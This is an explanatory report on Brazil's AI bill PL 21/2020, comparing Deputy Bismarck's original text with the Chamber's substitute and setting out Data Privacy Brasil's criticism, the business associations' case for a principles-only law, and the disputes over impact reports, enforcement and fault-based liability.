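# Data Privacy Brasil's criticism of PL 21/2020, the AI bill passed by Brazil's Chamber of Deputies

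## The bill and its two texts, from February 2020 to the Chamber's vote

PL 21/2020 (*projeto de lei*, or bill) proposed a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced it on 4 February 2020 in the Chamber of Deputies (Câmara dos Deputados), the lower house of Congress, and it became known as the Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial, the legal framework for AI. The Chamber passed it on 29 September 2021, after its rapporteur, Deputy Luísa Canziani, had completely rewritten it. It never became law. Senators shelved it on 10 December 2024, when they passed a different AI bill, according to the record of the Senate (Senado Federal), *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*.

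Data Privacy Brasil, one of the bill's critics, consists of a school and a non-profit association. By 2021 the school had taught privacy and data protection to more than 4,000 professionals. The association researches data protection and fundamental rights and takes the results to courts, legislators and government. Bruno Bioni founded the group and headed the association, which declares funding from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the digital rights organisation Access Now. The bill fell within the group's field because many AI systems run on personal data, and Bismarck's text referred several times to the LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018. The group had also answered the public consultation on the national AI strategy, which the federal government adopted in April 2021. It held that AI systems put freedom of religion, association and expression at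 risk, as well as privacy.

A federal bill in Brazil needs the approval of both houses of Congress before it goes to the president for signature. The house where it starts sends it to the other for review. In each house, a member called the rapporteur (*relator*) studies the bill and writes an opinion. The rapporteur can recommend the text as it stands or propose a substitute, a complete new text that members vote on instead. A substitute keeps the bill's number, so "PL 21/2020" refers to two very different documents. Members can also vote to put a bill under urgency procedure. It can then go to the floor before the committees have voted on it, and the rapporteur can deliver the opinion there on the day of the vote.

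### The original text

Bismarck's bill had 16 articles. The first set out principles, rights, duties and instruments of governance for the use of AI. The second defined terms, including four that matter for the rest of this report. An AI system was a computational process that, for objectives set by people, could make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. "AI agents" were the people and organisations, public or private, that developed such systems or operated and monitored them. "Interested parties" were everyone involved with a system or affected by it, even indirectly. An AI impact report was the agents' description of the system's life cycle and of their measures against its risks at each phase.

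Articles 3 to 5 set out values. Under Article 3, anyone interpreting the law had to take account of AI's importance for innovation, competitiveness, economic growth, and human and social development. Article 4 named five foundations:

- technological development and innovation;
- free enterprise and free competition;
- human rights and democratic values;
- equality, non-discrimination, plurality and labour rights;
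- privacy and data protection.

The aims in Article 5 included research into ethical AI "free of prejudice", higher productivity, less social and regional inequality, preparation of the labour market and international cooperation.

Article 6 added six principles for responsible use: beneficial purpose, human-centredness, non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, security, and accountability. Some were strictly worded. Non-discrimination meant the "impossibility" of using systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive ends, and accountability meant that agents had to demonstrate that they complied and had adopted effective measures.

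Article 7 gave interested parties the right to know which institution was responsible for a system, to obtain clear information about the criteria and procedures that affected them adversely, and to find out how the system used their sensitive data (in the LGPD, categories such as health, religion and political opinion). The information about criteria and procedures excluded trade secrets. People could exercise these rights at any time by writing to the responsible institution. Article 8 allowed interested parties to defend their rights in court, alone or collectively, through existing legal procedures.

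Article 9 placed six duties on AI agents. They had to:

- disclose publicly who was responsible for the system;
- supply the information about criteria and procedures that Article 7 promised;
- make sure that the data complied with the LGPD;
- deploy a system only after an adequate assessment of its aims, benefits and risks and, where they were responsible for establishing it, shut it down if human control was no longer possible;
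- answer, as the law provides, for the system's decisions;
- protect the system continuously against cyberattack.

Most of the remaining articles dealt with the state. Article 10 set guidelines for federal, state and municipal governments, including a preference for open technologies and standards and the creation of governance mechanisms with seats for business, civil society and universities. Article 11 let public bodies build and run AI under the same rules as private agents. Under Article 12 the state was to make its own adoption of AI easier, to improve efficiency and lower costs. Article 13 allowed governments to ask agents to publish impact reports if they justified the need. Articles 14 and 15 covered education, training and studies of good practice.

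None of the 16 articles set a fine or any other penalty, and none created or named an authority to supervise AI agents. A principles-only law states values and aims but few specific duties, and has no penalties or supervising body of its own. Bismarck's text came close to this, but Articles 7 and 9 did contain real rights and duties.

An injured person could still sue, but the text did not specify which liability rule would apply. Article 9 made agents answer for a system's decisions "as the law provides", and Brazilian law provides two rules. If a bank's scoring system wrongly refuses someone a loan, fault-based liability, which Brazilian lawyers call subjective, requires the applicant to show that the bank acted with intent or negligence. Strict liability, which they call objective, requires the applicant to show only the harm and its connection with the bank's system, so even a careful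 bank is liable. The choice between the two may well decide the case when the applicant cannot inspect how the software works.

### From the urgency vote to the floor

On 6 July 2021, while the bill was still before the Chamber's science and technology committee, deputies approved a request for urgency. The Chamber's summary of the sitting, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021), records a vote on that request, but Digital Policy Alert's online timeline, *Introduced Bill 21/2020 to House of Representatives*, lists the bill itself as approved that day. Canziani later told a hearing that one purpose of the request had been to bring the discussion to the plenary and give the subject prominence, according to remarks reproduced by the software industry association ABES. She promised a good deal of dialogue and listening before any vote.

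The committee held hearings on the bill. On 8 July it heard Paulo Curado, innovation director of the private research centre CPQD, and on 30 August it heard Rony Vainzof, speaking for the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp. Vainzof proposed that, for AI that does not pose a high risk, voluntarily adopting a code of conduct or a good-practice seal should count as evidence of proper governance. The substitute contains a similar provision, under which codes of conduct "may serve as indicative elements of compliance", but the similarity alone does not prove that Canziani took the idea from Fiesp.

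Bioni also spoke at one of the committee's hearings, and Data Privacy Brasil followed up with its technical note, a written opinion addressed to the committee, Bismarck and Canziani. The note is undated, but its footnotes cite web pages accessed on 26 and 27 August 2021, about a month before the vote. Its annex prints Bismarck's 16 articles under the heading "original text", with proposed new wording beside them. The group was therefore criticising the original text, before the substitute appeared, and every article number in its note refers to Bismarck's version.

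The Chamber took up the bill on 29 September. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021), deputies first dealt with a motion to take it off the day's agenda, and then Canziani delivered her opinion. Leo de Brito of the Workers' Party (PT) asked for adjustments to the text, but the party later withdrew its obstruction motions and the vote went ahead. The deputies were considering a "global substitutive sub-amendment", the Chamber's term for a rapporteur's rewrite of the whole bill at that stage.

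The law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021) gives the result as 413 votes to 15 and reports that deputies rejected two amendments. One concerned diversity measures in public administration. The other would have required an impact report for high-risk AI, one of Data Privacy Brasil's requests. The next day the Chamber sent the bill to the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, with a letter that is available in English translation in the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020).

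### What the substitute changed

The official Portuguese text of the bill, which the Câmara dos Deputados dated 30 September 2021, has 10 articles. The changes begin in Article 1, where the law now establishes foundations, principles and guidelines, and the words "rights", "duties" and "instruments of governance" no longer appear.

Canziani removed five of the six definitions in Article 2, including those of AI agents, interested parties and the impact report, and narrowed the remaining one, that of an AI system. A system now had to be able to learn to perceive and interpret its surroundings, and the law did not apply to automation that only follows predefined parameters.

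The Chamber's text has no equivalent of the rule of interpretation in Article 3 of Bismarck's bill. Its Article 3 instead sets out the aims, which became more economic. They now included Brazil's competitive position in global value chains, along with protection of the environment, but no longer ethical AI free of prejudice or the reduction of inequality. The foundations in Article 4 grew from five to fifteen, with additions including freedom of expression, national defence, the encouragement of self-regulation and the freedom of business models. The list kept human rights, non-discrimination and data protection but dropped equality and labour rights, which Bismarck had named expressly.

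The principles, now in Article 5, increased from six to eight, and several became weaker. The "impossibility" of discriminatory use became "mitigation of the possibility". Respect for human dignity and privacy now applies only when a system deals with matters relating to human beings. A new principle of neutrality only recommends that developers and operators look for unlawful biases and reduce them. Another new principle lets developers train systems on copyrighted material without infringing copyright, provided that this does not harm the owner's normal exploitation of the work.

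Articles 7 to 9 had set out the rights and duties. Canziani kept none of these articles, but some of their content appears elsewhere, as the comparison below shows.

| Original text | Nearest provision in the substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know the institution responsible, and the duty to disclose it (Arts. 7, I and 9, I) | Right to know who operates the system (Art. 5, V, b) | Kept in substance as a right; no separate duty of public disclosure |
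| Information on criteria and procedures that affect a person adversely (Arts. 7, II and 9, II) | Information on general criteria, where there is potential for a relevant risk to fundamental rights (Art. 5, V, c) | Weakened |
| Information on the use of one's sensitive data (Art. 7, III) | None | Dropped |
| Requests to the responsible institution at any time (Art. 7, § 2) | None | Dropped |
| Individual or collective action in court (Art. 8) | None | Dropped |
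| Duty to make sure that data comply with the LGPD (Art. 9, III) | Harmony with the LGPD, as a foundation (Art. 4, XV) | Weakened |
| Assessment before deployment (Art. 9, IV) | None; risk management is a general principle (Art. 5, VI) | Dropped |
| Shutdown when human control is no longer possible (Art. 9, IV) | None | Dropped |
| Duty to answer for a system's decisions (Art. 9, V) | Responsibility within the limits of each agent's participation (Art. 5, VII); guidelines on liability (Art. 6) | Rewritten |
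| Continuous protection against cyberattack (Art. 9, VI) | Reasonable and economically viable safety measures (Art. 5, VI) | Weakened |
| Publication of impact reports at a government's request (Art. 13) | Information to the authorities on safety measures, in high-risk cases (Art. 6, § 2) | Weakened |

Some losses are more serious than others. Article 8 had only referred to court procedures that exist anyway, and the LGPD binds whoever processes personal data whether or not an AI law repeats it. Losing the assessment before deployment and the duty to shut down a runaway system is more serious, because there Bismarck's text went beyond the data protection law. The public also lost the prospect of reading the impact report. An authority could still ask about safety measures, but nothing obliged it to publish the answers.

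Canziani also made some protections more explicit. Bismarck's transparency principle, in Article 6, already called for informing interested parties about their interactions with AI systems, including at work. The substitute left out the workplace but worded the principle as a right to be told when one is communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. It also called for future liability rules to be based on fault by default, but made agents strictly liable for harm to consumers and public bodies liable for damage their staff cause to others.

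The provisions for the public sector shrank to a list of guidelines in Article 7. The list kept investment, training, interoperability and the state's own use of AI, but dropped the preference for open technologies and the requirement that public bodies follow the same rules as private agents. Governments were now to encourage the creation of collaborative governance mechanisms, instead of establishing them as Bismarck had proposed.

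The largest addition to the original text concerns regulation and supervision. Under Article 6, authorities are to regulate AI sector by sector and in proportion to concrete risks, after public consultation and an analysis of regulatory impact, with specific rules only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. Article 8 makes sectoral bodies responsible, under regulations from the federal executive, for monitoring risk management, recognising self-regulatory institutions and "establish[ing] rights, duties and responsibilities". Bismarck's text had assigned supervision to nobody. But most of the duties would now exist only if regulators wrote them, and under Article 6 they were to write as few as possible. Like the original, the substitute had no penalties, so it fits the description of a principles-only law better than the text that Data Privacy Brasil had criticised.

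The two versions were easy to confuse even at the time. A week after the vote, the law firm BMA (2021) told its clients that the bill required AI agents to ensure their data complied with the LGPD. That duty was in Article 9 of Bismarck's text but not in the version the deputies passed.

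## What Data Privacy Brasil argued and what it asked for

Data Privacy Brasil wrote its technical note about the version that still contained that duty, and found even that version too weak. Its main criticism was that Bismarck had chosen to write a statute but filled it with principles so general that it lost much of a statute's coercive power. Lawyers call a statute hard law because the state can compel people to obey it. Ethical frameworks, technical standards and codes of conduct are soft law, which may change how people behave but isn't legally binding. The group argued that Congress would miss the chance to regulate, "even minimally", a subject of enormous social and economic impact.

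The group took its idea of a principle from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. For Alexy, a principle requires people to achieve something as far as the law and the facts allow, so they can satisfy it to a greater or lesser degree. "Systems shall be transparent" is such a principle, and a company that publishes one vague paragraph about its software has arguably met it in part. A rule that the company must publish a report before launch leaves much less room for dispute about whether it has complied.

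The group thought ethics codes had the same weakness, because nobody supervises the companies and public bodies that adopt them or can force them to comply. It added that this approach treats harm as something that happens to individuals, who can protect themselves by choosing well in a free market, even though AI can harm a whole society. It argued that the older debate about regulating the internet had already shown that this approach fails.

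Data Privacy Brasil also claimed that the bill ran against the international trend and that Brazil risked entering the debate late. These claims are less convincing, because a country with binding general rules on AI in August 2021 would have been early. The group acknowledged that most national initiatives had relied on soft law, and the European Union regulation it cited as a model was still a proposal. ABES reported that Fábio Cozman, who directed the AI centre at the University of São Paulo, told the Chamber's science and technology committee in July that the EU hoped to discuss the proposal over the next two or three years.

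The group wanted a mixture of principles and firmer rules. It saw a role for principles partly because command-and-control regulation, in which the state defines exactly what it permits and forbids and punishes breaches, had also proved insufficient. In addition, some governance tools may not fully work on AI systems that are black boxes, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but not how they get from one to the other. Until institutions are mature enough to set specific duties, principles can guide developers and give campaigners and public bodies something to invoke. The software industry, by contrast, counted the substitute's "structure of principles" as one of the text's strengths in a manifesto by ABES (2021).

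### Bioni's testimony and the 2020 submission

In its note, Data Privacy Brasil did not give the date of Bioni's testimony before the science and technology committee or summarize what he said. ABES's account of the 8 July hearing does not mention Bioni. Gustavo Rodrigues of IRIS, a research institute on internet and society, made a similar case that day. He described an "abyss" between companies' lists of principles and the discriminatory use of AI, and asked deputies to go beyond ethics to rights and obligations.

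The group's written argument began with *Contribuição da Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa à Consulta Pública* (Bioni, Zanatta and colleagues, 2020), its April 2020 response to the government's consultation on the national AI strategy. The note cites this submission repeatedly. Bioni, who wrote its chapter on regulation, argued that companies left to organise themselves do not secure the public interest, giving the financial crisis as an example, but that the state cannot standardise the use of AI in every sector on its own either. Bioni proposed a hybrid in which public and private bodies both regulate and submit to regulation.

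Bioni thought Brazil already had many of the legal tools for this. Recent laws required federal regulators to analyse the impact of a new rule before issuing it, and required or encouraged them to consult the public. The submission's main proposal was to ask something similar of those who build and use AI.

### Foundations, aims and new principles

Data Privacy Brasil's first requests in the note concerned the bill's values. It called the language on fundamental rights timid and the aims excessively economic. In the note's annex, it reordered the foundations in Article 4, moving innovation and free enterprise from the top of the list to the bottom. It also added a new first foundation, informational self-determination, which is a person's say over how others use information about them. The term already appeared in the LGPD. The group also connected it with a 2020 Supreme Court case about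 a measure that made phone companies share customer data with the national statistics institute, where Justice Gilmar Mendes wrote that data protection now extends beyond a private sphere to include a right to governance, transparency and review of how others process data.

The group proposed similar changes to Articles 3 and 5. Interpreters of the law would weigh fundamental rights alongside competitiveness, and the aims would include consumer protection, public awareness of AI and human-centred use. The group kept the economic aims and proposed adding free enterprise and competition to Article 5, because companies that hold large stores of data can use them to keep rivals out. These requests are modest by the group's own standard, since a better-balanced list of values would still impose no obligations.

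Article 6 would grow from six principles to nine, with the addition of inclusion, precaution and prevention. Inclusion would require those who design or adopt a system to involve a diverse community, including the people the system affects. Precaution would require the AI agent to assess the system's risk before use and weigh it against the benefit to society. If the agent decides to use the system, prevention would require it to keep testing and auditing the system for faults for as long as it runs.

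Precaution comes from environmental law, and the group conceded that it has more than eleven meanings. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Bioni and colleagues had sorted the possible versions into three strengths:

- **Weak:** uncertainty about the risks of an AI system justifies neither stopping its use nor imposing duties to control and study the risks.
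- **Moderate:** uncertainty justifies such duties, but the company still decides whether to go ahead.
- **Strong:** a threat of harm makes precautions compulsory, the company has to prove its case for using the system, and the public takes part in the decision.

Their example of the strong version was San Francisco's rules on surveillance technology, including facial recognition. The rules presume that the risks outweigh the benefits. A city department that wants the technology has to show otherwise in an impact report, which the city attorney reviews and the supervisory board must approve.

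The technical note's version of the precautionary principle falls between moderate and strong. It also includes public participation, as in San Francisco. As uncertainty turns into a threat to fundamental rights, the agent loses discretion and must adopt more safeguards. In the gravest cases, using AI is no longer legitimate. But the group did not propose shifting the burden of proof or giving any body the power to refuse approval.

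The group's draft wording is also broader than its reasoning. The annex defines precaution as prior analysis of risk "through public deliberations and decision-making processes" and sets no threshold for when this applies. Read literally, this would require a public process before a company installed a spam filter. To avoid this, Congress would have had to add the sliding scale that the group described in its argument but left out of its proposed article.

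### The AI impact report

Data Privacy Brasil tried to turn principles into a duty that others could check, mainly through the impact report. It welcomed the report's inclusion in Bismarck's bill, but the bill made publication depend on a government's request and gave almost no detail about the procedure.

Brazil had recently encountered that problem with the LGPD. The law provides for impact reports on personal data and lists their minimum content: the types of data, the methods of collection and security, and the safeguards. But it does not specify which risks make a report compulsory or whether the public may read it. Bioni and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the instrument would never succeed without basic rules on these points, and Data Privacy Brasil told deputies that the gap was causing legal uncertainty.

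It asked for a compulsory report before anyone deploys a high-risk system. The document would be public and would describe:

- how the system works, its aims and the techniques behind it;
- the categories and sources of the personal data;
- the method of risk analysis;
- the participation of interested parties;
- internal reviews and audits;
- safeguards against risks to fundamental rights and the exercise of citizenship.

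The group wanted the people affected to help write the report, not just read it. The 2020 submission gives two reasons. First, if only specialists assess the risks, the report becomes the kind of technocratic formality it should prevent. Second, companies in a hybrid system share in regulatory decisions, but only the state has to consult the public and justify itself. Bioni and colleagues reasoned that, in fairness, companies that gain some of a regulator's power should also accept some of its obligations.

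The note draws its evidence mostly from foreign practice. It cites an August 2021 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, which examined more than 40 policies on algorithmic accountability from 20 national and local governments. The study's conditions for success included clear legal incentives and properly resourced public participation. The note also describes Canada's assessment tool. Departments complete it while designing a project and again before they start using the system, answering questions about where the data comes from, whether the system replaces a human decision, and whether anyone can audit it.

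These examples all come from the public sector, and AI Now's model, which the group also cites, is for public agencies. They support a duty on government departments fairly well, but they are much less useful for working out how a private company would draft a report with its customers, or what that would cost a small developer. The group did not discuss either question.

It also did not define "high-risk" in the annex. The note quotes the national AI strategy's examples, life-threatening health operations and the monitoring of public spaces, and suggests the EU's proposed risk classification as a possible method, but it includes neither in its draft wording. Private agents' duty depends entirely on the term, so a company could avoid the report by arguing that its system was not high-risk.

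### Article 9 applied to benefit claims

Suppose a social security agency buys software to score benefit claims for likely fraud, and officials suspend payment on the highest-scoring claims while they investigate. Vainzof (2021), in *Princípios, direitos e deveres para o uso de IA (PL 21/2020)*, told the committee about a comparable Dutch system, which estimated the risk of social security fraud. A court ruled that system unlawful because its rules were not clear and verifiable enough.

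Under Article 9(IV) as Bismarck introduced it, the agency may deploy the software only after an "adequate assessment" of its aims, benefits and risks at each phase. The article sets no test of adequacy and requires nothing in writing, so officials could simply hold a meeting or write a memo kept on file. A claimant who lost a month's income could ask for the criteria under Article 7, within the limits of trade secrecy, but that article gives no right to see the assessment. Article 13 lets a government request publication of an impact report, but here it would be asking one of its own agencies.

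Data Privacy Brasil proposed adding a phrase to Article 9(IV) so that the assessment of a high-risk system must "necessarily" take the form of an AI impact report. Together with the new definition in Article 2, this would give outsiders a report to examine. If the developers had trained the software on past fraud investigations, for example, an association of claimants could learn this from the report before the launch. It could then object that investigators had always concentrated on poor districts, so the software would too. Data Privacy Brasil did not change the duty to shut the system down if human control is no longer possible.

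Because the agency is a public body, other proposed articles would also require it to publish a report whatever the level of risk, keep the report up to date, and hold a public deliberation open to all interested parties before adopting the software.

A private insurer with similar software could comply more easily. In its comments beside Article 9, the group asked that all interested parties help draw up the report, but it did not put this into the article itself. The definition only includes their participation among the things the report describes. On a literal reading, a report stating that nobody had taken part would still meet the definition. The insurer's critics would then have to rely on the principles of precaution and inclusion, and the group considered norms of that kind too weak.

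If the agency launched the software without a report, the annex would impose no fine and give no official the power to stop it. A claimant would have to go to court, where the rewritten article would still help because a missing report is much easier to prove than an inadequate assessment.

### Government use and the council

Data Privacy Brasil approved of Bismarck's decision to cover public bodies, but wanted a separate chapter for them, as in Brazil's 2014 internet law. It wanted this because of the imbalance of power between state and citizen, which is greatest in services that people cannot do without, such as health, education and benefits. The constitution also requires public administration to act openly, and the group concluded that a system nobody can audit or understand is incompatible with that requirement, even when the risk is low. It also argued that openness lets outsiders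 check whether the system delivers the efficiency that officials promised.

The annex's proposed chapter would allow a public body to use AI only if it explained the system's purpose and safeguards, trained its staff, set up audits, and let citizens understand the criteria and data behind an automated decision about them. Guidelines would call for representative data and for checks for bias before use and periodically afterwards.

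The group argued that once the state adopts an AI system, business secrecy cannot prevent transparency and audit, but the draft omits this demand. The proposed chapter has no rule on business secrets, and its only mention of secrecy, in an item on accessibility, preserves it. The annex also keeps the exceptions for commercial and industrial secrets in Articles 6, 7 and 9, which apply to both public and private systems. A supplier could have cited these exceptions to refuse to show its code to an auditor.

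Data Privacy Brasil's last major request was a multisector council to support enforcement. Article 10 of the bill already called for governance mechanisms with seats for several sectors, but the group found this too open-ended because it didn't specify their form or functions. It cited as examples the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, a long-standing body with members from several sectors, and the consultative council that the LGPD created to advise the data protection authority. Such a council, it argued, would bring in expertise from different sectors and keep their regulators from working in isolation.

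The group listed options for Congress but declined to choose among them or draft an article. The options included equal representation for government and civil society, election or appointment of members, and advisory or decision-making powers. By the group's own account, Brazilian councils usually cannot bind anyone and do not carry out or monitor policy. A council of the usual type would therefore have made the law better informed but could not have enforced it.

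The group's proposed Article 20 would have left enforcement with existing regulators, with the competent bodies coordinating to implement the law. The group did not ask for a single AI authority. To support this position, it quoted the commentator Ivo Correa, who warned against a "super powerful" AI regulator and against giving the job to the data protection authority.

### What the group left alone

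The annex has no suggestions or comments on Articles 7 and 8, which cover the rights of interested parties and their defence in court. In Article 9, the group rewrote only the item on assessment. It kept the item under which agents answer for a system's decisions "as the law provides", so it did not choose between fault-based and strict liability. It strengthened the principle of accountability, under which agents would have to demonstrate that their measures work, but that principle does not determine who pays when someone suffers harm. The group also did not propose a schedule of penalties, although the lack of coercion was its main complaint.

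The note therefore did not criticize the bill for lacking rights or liability rules. Bismarck's text listed rights, and the group accepted that list as it stood. Articles 7 and 9 contained enforceable rights and duties, and Article 8 confirmed that people could go to court over them. The group never explained why that was not enough, though it could have argued that few benefit claimants can afford to sue a ministry over software they have never seen.

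The complaint about missing rights fits the substitute much better, since Canziani removed most of those rights after the group had written. The complaint about liability came from other critics, including Paulo Rená of IRIS, who raised it with the Senate's commission of jurists in 2022. *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, his slides for that presentation, repeated the charge that the text had little normative force and added that its liability regime was "inconsistent and harmful".

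## The case for a principles-only law and the dispute over liability and enforcement

Canziani submitted the substitute on 28 September 2021, the day before the vote. Fifteen business associations, representing software companies, internet platforms, credit bureaus, retailers and others, backed it in ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial*.

The associations' first argument was about timing. Governments in the United States and Europe were still arguing about how to regulate AI, and agreed on little except that regulation should start from risk. The associations wanted Brazil to pass a short law of principles first and let Congress and regulators add detail later, once people had watched how companies and public bodies used AI in particular sectors. One group of critics partly supported them on this. In August 2021 Salomão, Leme and colleagues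 wrote in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a note for the research foundation Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), that Bismarck had good reason to be cautious in February 2020, because no other country then had a legislative proposal that dealt with responsibility and risk in detail.

The associations also argued that AI is a much wider subject than personal data. A company can use it to prospect for oil or raise crop yields without processing anyone's data, so a law built around privacy would fit AI badly. They wanted to encourage good practice without banning anything in advance, and to leave questions such as bias to the regulators who know each sector. In 2020, for example, the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, issued its own rules on ethics, transparency and governance for AI in the judiciary without needing a general AI law.

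Finally, they held that the constitution and existing statutes already protect individual rights. They also argued that Brazil needed no new authority or special penalties for AI, because public money was short and the country already had regulators and courts.

### The speeches in the Chamber

On the floor, Canziani relied more on foreign models and investment. According to the news site Congresso em Foco, she told deputies that the text took risk-based management from the European Union and its concepts of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. She said that failing to approve it that day would inhibit investment. Valtenir Pereira of the MDB party said that AI was advancing science, farming and economic growth around the world and that Brazil could not fall behind.

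The comparison with the EU overstated the bill's similarity to the European proposal, which would have required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document their work and arrange human supervision, with heavy fines for breaches. Canziani kept the idea that regulation should be proportionate to risk but left out the obligations that made it binding.

Bismarck gave his reasons mainly in the justification he attached to the bill in 2020, where, according to Salomão and colleagues, he wrote that its principles, rights and duties would be compulsory. According to the Câmara dos Deputados summary of the September sitting, he congratulated Canziani and asked deputies to approve her text, although it had lost most of those duties. He also thanked Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who had co-written the FGV note. That note's first recommendation was to add penalties, which neither version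 of the bill had.

Talíria Petrone spoke against the bill for the left-wing PSOL, the only party to oppose it, and complained of too little discussion and too few hearings. The FGV researchers had made a similar complaint about the urgency procedure, pointing out that the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions before publishing its proposal.

The substitute itself also weakens the associations' plan to legislate in two steps. Article 6 allows specific rules only as a last resort, after public consultation and an impact analysis. Regulators must also weigh a system's risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. Together, these requirements would slow down the later rules that were supposed to make a short law acceptable, though some are sensible precautions. Banks and telephone companies have specialised regulators who could do this work, but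 it is less clear who would do it for software that sorts job applicants.

### Enforcement

Data Privacy Brasil and the associations were closer on enforcement than their language suggests. Both wanted to leave supervision to existing bodies, and Data Privacy Brasil proposed no fines. They disagreed over whether the law should contain duties specific enough for those bodies to enforce, such as the compulsory impact report Data Privacy Brasil requested.

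The associations' argument works well where another law already imposes the duty, as the LGPD does for personal data. It fails for duties that only an AI law would create, because existing authorities would have no breach to punish. Deputies rejected a Workers' Party amendment on impact reports that would have filled part of this gap.

Unlike Data Privacy Brasil, the FGV researchers thought the original text was plainly binding. In their view, its duties applied to everyone who built or ran AI systems, and Article 9 in particular had an "imperative and coercive character". They distinguished coercion from sanction, since the state can force someone to comply with a rule even if the law sets no punishment for breaking it. For instance, a court could order a company to disclose who was responsible for a system, but could not fine it for failing to do so before the order.

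Although the FGV researchers thought the bill was binding, they considered it insufficient because it neither allocated responsibilities clearly nor set penalties. They asked for penalties like those in the EU proposal, which included fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Data Privacy Brasil thought the bill lacked coercive force but did not ask for penalties. FGV's view that the bill was binding is easier to defend on the original text, but it does not apply to the substitute, which lost Article 9.

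Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a coalition of 51 civil society and academic organisations, examined the substitute itself in a letter to the Senate's commission of jurists. It argued that supervision requires obligations and penalties for those who ignore them. A principles-only law has neither, so any regulator created under it would have nothing to do. This is a good argument against adding an authority to the substitute without changing the rest.

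The coalition was less sure whether Brazil needed a new authority, and it left the question open. It questioned the habit of proposing another supervisory body for every new technology, a view close to that of the business associations. But it also asked whether a law without an independent, separately funded body might have no effect in practice.

These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about innovation. The associations feared that early restrictions would hurt Brazil's development. Data Privacy Brasil had already argued that rules based on fundamental rights are no barrier to innovation. Its argument depends partly on how it defines real innovation, which it says improves the lives of everyone involved and does more than produce economic gains.

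### The fault rule

Article 6(VI) of the substitute provoked the sharpest criticism. It concerns the rules on the liability of those who develop and operate AI systems. Unless another law provides otherwise, these rules must "be based on subjective liability", meaning fault. They must also take account of:

- each agent's actual part in what happened;
- the specific harm that the rules aim to prevent or repair;
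- how agents can show compliance through reasonable efforts, in line with international standards and best market practice.

A serious argument for a rule of this kind is that several companies may contribute to one AI system, and a developer who supplied a sound component may have no control over how a customer uses it. If the developer must pay however careful it was, some useful products may never reach the market. The business associations defended the rule along these lines, praising the substitute for tying responsibility to each agent's activities and participation. They did not mention fault, however, and Congress could make companies strictly liable while still dividing the damages according to what each one did.

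The article is also less direct than many critics assumed. It appears in a list of guidelines that public authorities must follow when they regulate AI, so on a literal reading it directs rule-makers and does not give judges a rule for deciding cases. Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the research institute IRIS's submission to the jurists, treated this as part of the problem. The bill referred to other laws without making clear when each would apply, and it named no standard liability regime for harm caused by AI. This would leave companies unsure what they could be held liable for and injured people unsure what they had to prove.

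Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected that fault is the wrong test for systems that act with some autonomy. It gave the example of price-fixing. If competing shops use software that learns to keep prices high without any manager ordering it to, each company can plead that it did not know and was not at fault. The exception for other laws might already cover such a case, since the substitute elsewhere requires harmony with Brazil's competition law. But a company can use the same defence whenever it can attribute a harmful decision to its software.

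### A wrongful arrest

Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Promoting irresponsible AI*, a commentary published while the Senate was considering the bill, gives the more striking example of police in Rio de Janeiro and other states wrongly arresting people after face-recognition errors. It warns that the fault rule would place an enormous burden on anyone seeking compensation. It adds that 90 per cent of the people police detained using face recognition in 2019, among cases with data on skin colour, had darker skin. That figure is a reason to worry about who is harmed by the errors, but it does not show how many of the arrests were mistaken.

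Suppose a camera in a railway station matches a passer-by to a photograph of a wanted man. Officers arrest him, and two days later his fingerprints show that he is someone else. By then he has lost his job. He could sue the company that supplied the software, the state whose police arrested him, or both.

If he sues the company under a fault rule, he has to prove the harm, that the false match led to it, and that the company acted with intent or negligence. Its engineers might have trained the system on too few dark-skinned faces, for example, or ignored tests showing a high error rate. The evidence for this is in the company's files. The substitute's right to information would give him only general criteria, and the company could still withhold trade secrets. The company could reply that it had tested the product according to best market practice. It might also blame the police for accepting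 weak matches, and he would then have to work out which of the two had been careless.

Under strict liability, the arrested man would have to prove the false match, the arrest, the harm and the connection between them. He would not need to know how the engineers behaved. He could still lose, for example if the company persuaded the court that the officers would have arrested him anyway. But the dispute would be about what caused the arrest, and he would have much better evidence on that than on the engineers' conduct.

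The critics' example works less well for the claim against the state. Article 6, § 4 of the text published by the Câmara dos Deputados, on public bodies' liability for their staff, mentions intent and fault only for cases where the state later tries to recover the money from the person responsible. The arrested man would therefore not have to prove that the officers were negligent. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's commentary mentions neither this paragraph nor § 3, on consumers.

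| Who sues whom | Provision in the substitute | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone against a public body, or a private company providing a public service | Art. 6, § 4 | Harm, and that staff caused it while acting officially |
| A consumer against a company | Art. 6, § 3 | Harm, and its connection with the company's AI system |
| Anyone else against a company | Rules made under Art. 6(VI), unless another law provides otherwise | Harm, the connection, and intent or negligence |

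The associations were largely right that existing law would still govern consumer relations and dealings with the state. For example, a bank customer locked out of an account by a malfunctioning system would not have to prove fault. The critics overstated the bill's effect when they wrote that any individual harmed by an AI system would have to prove fault.

The two paragraphs still leave gaps. Under § 3, a company pays only "within the limits" of its actual participation in the harm, so a consumer might have to pursue several companies for a share each. Under § 4, the public body's staff must have caused the damage. If software stopped someone's benefits with no official involved, a government lawyer could argue that no staff member caused the harm. A court might well reject that argument, but § 4 does not rule it out.

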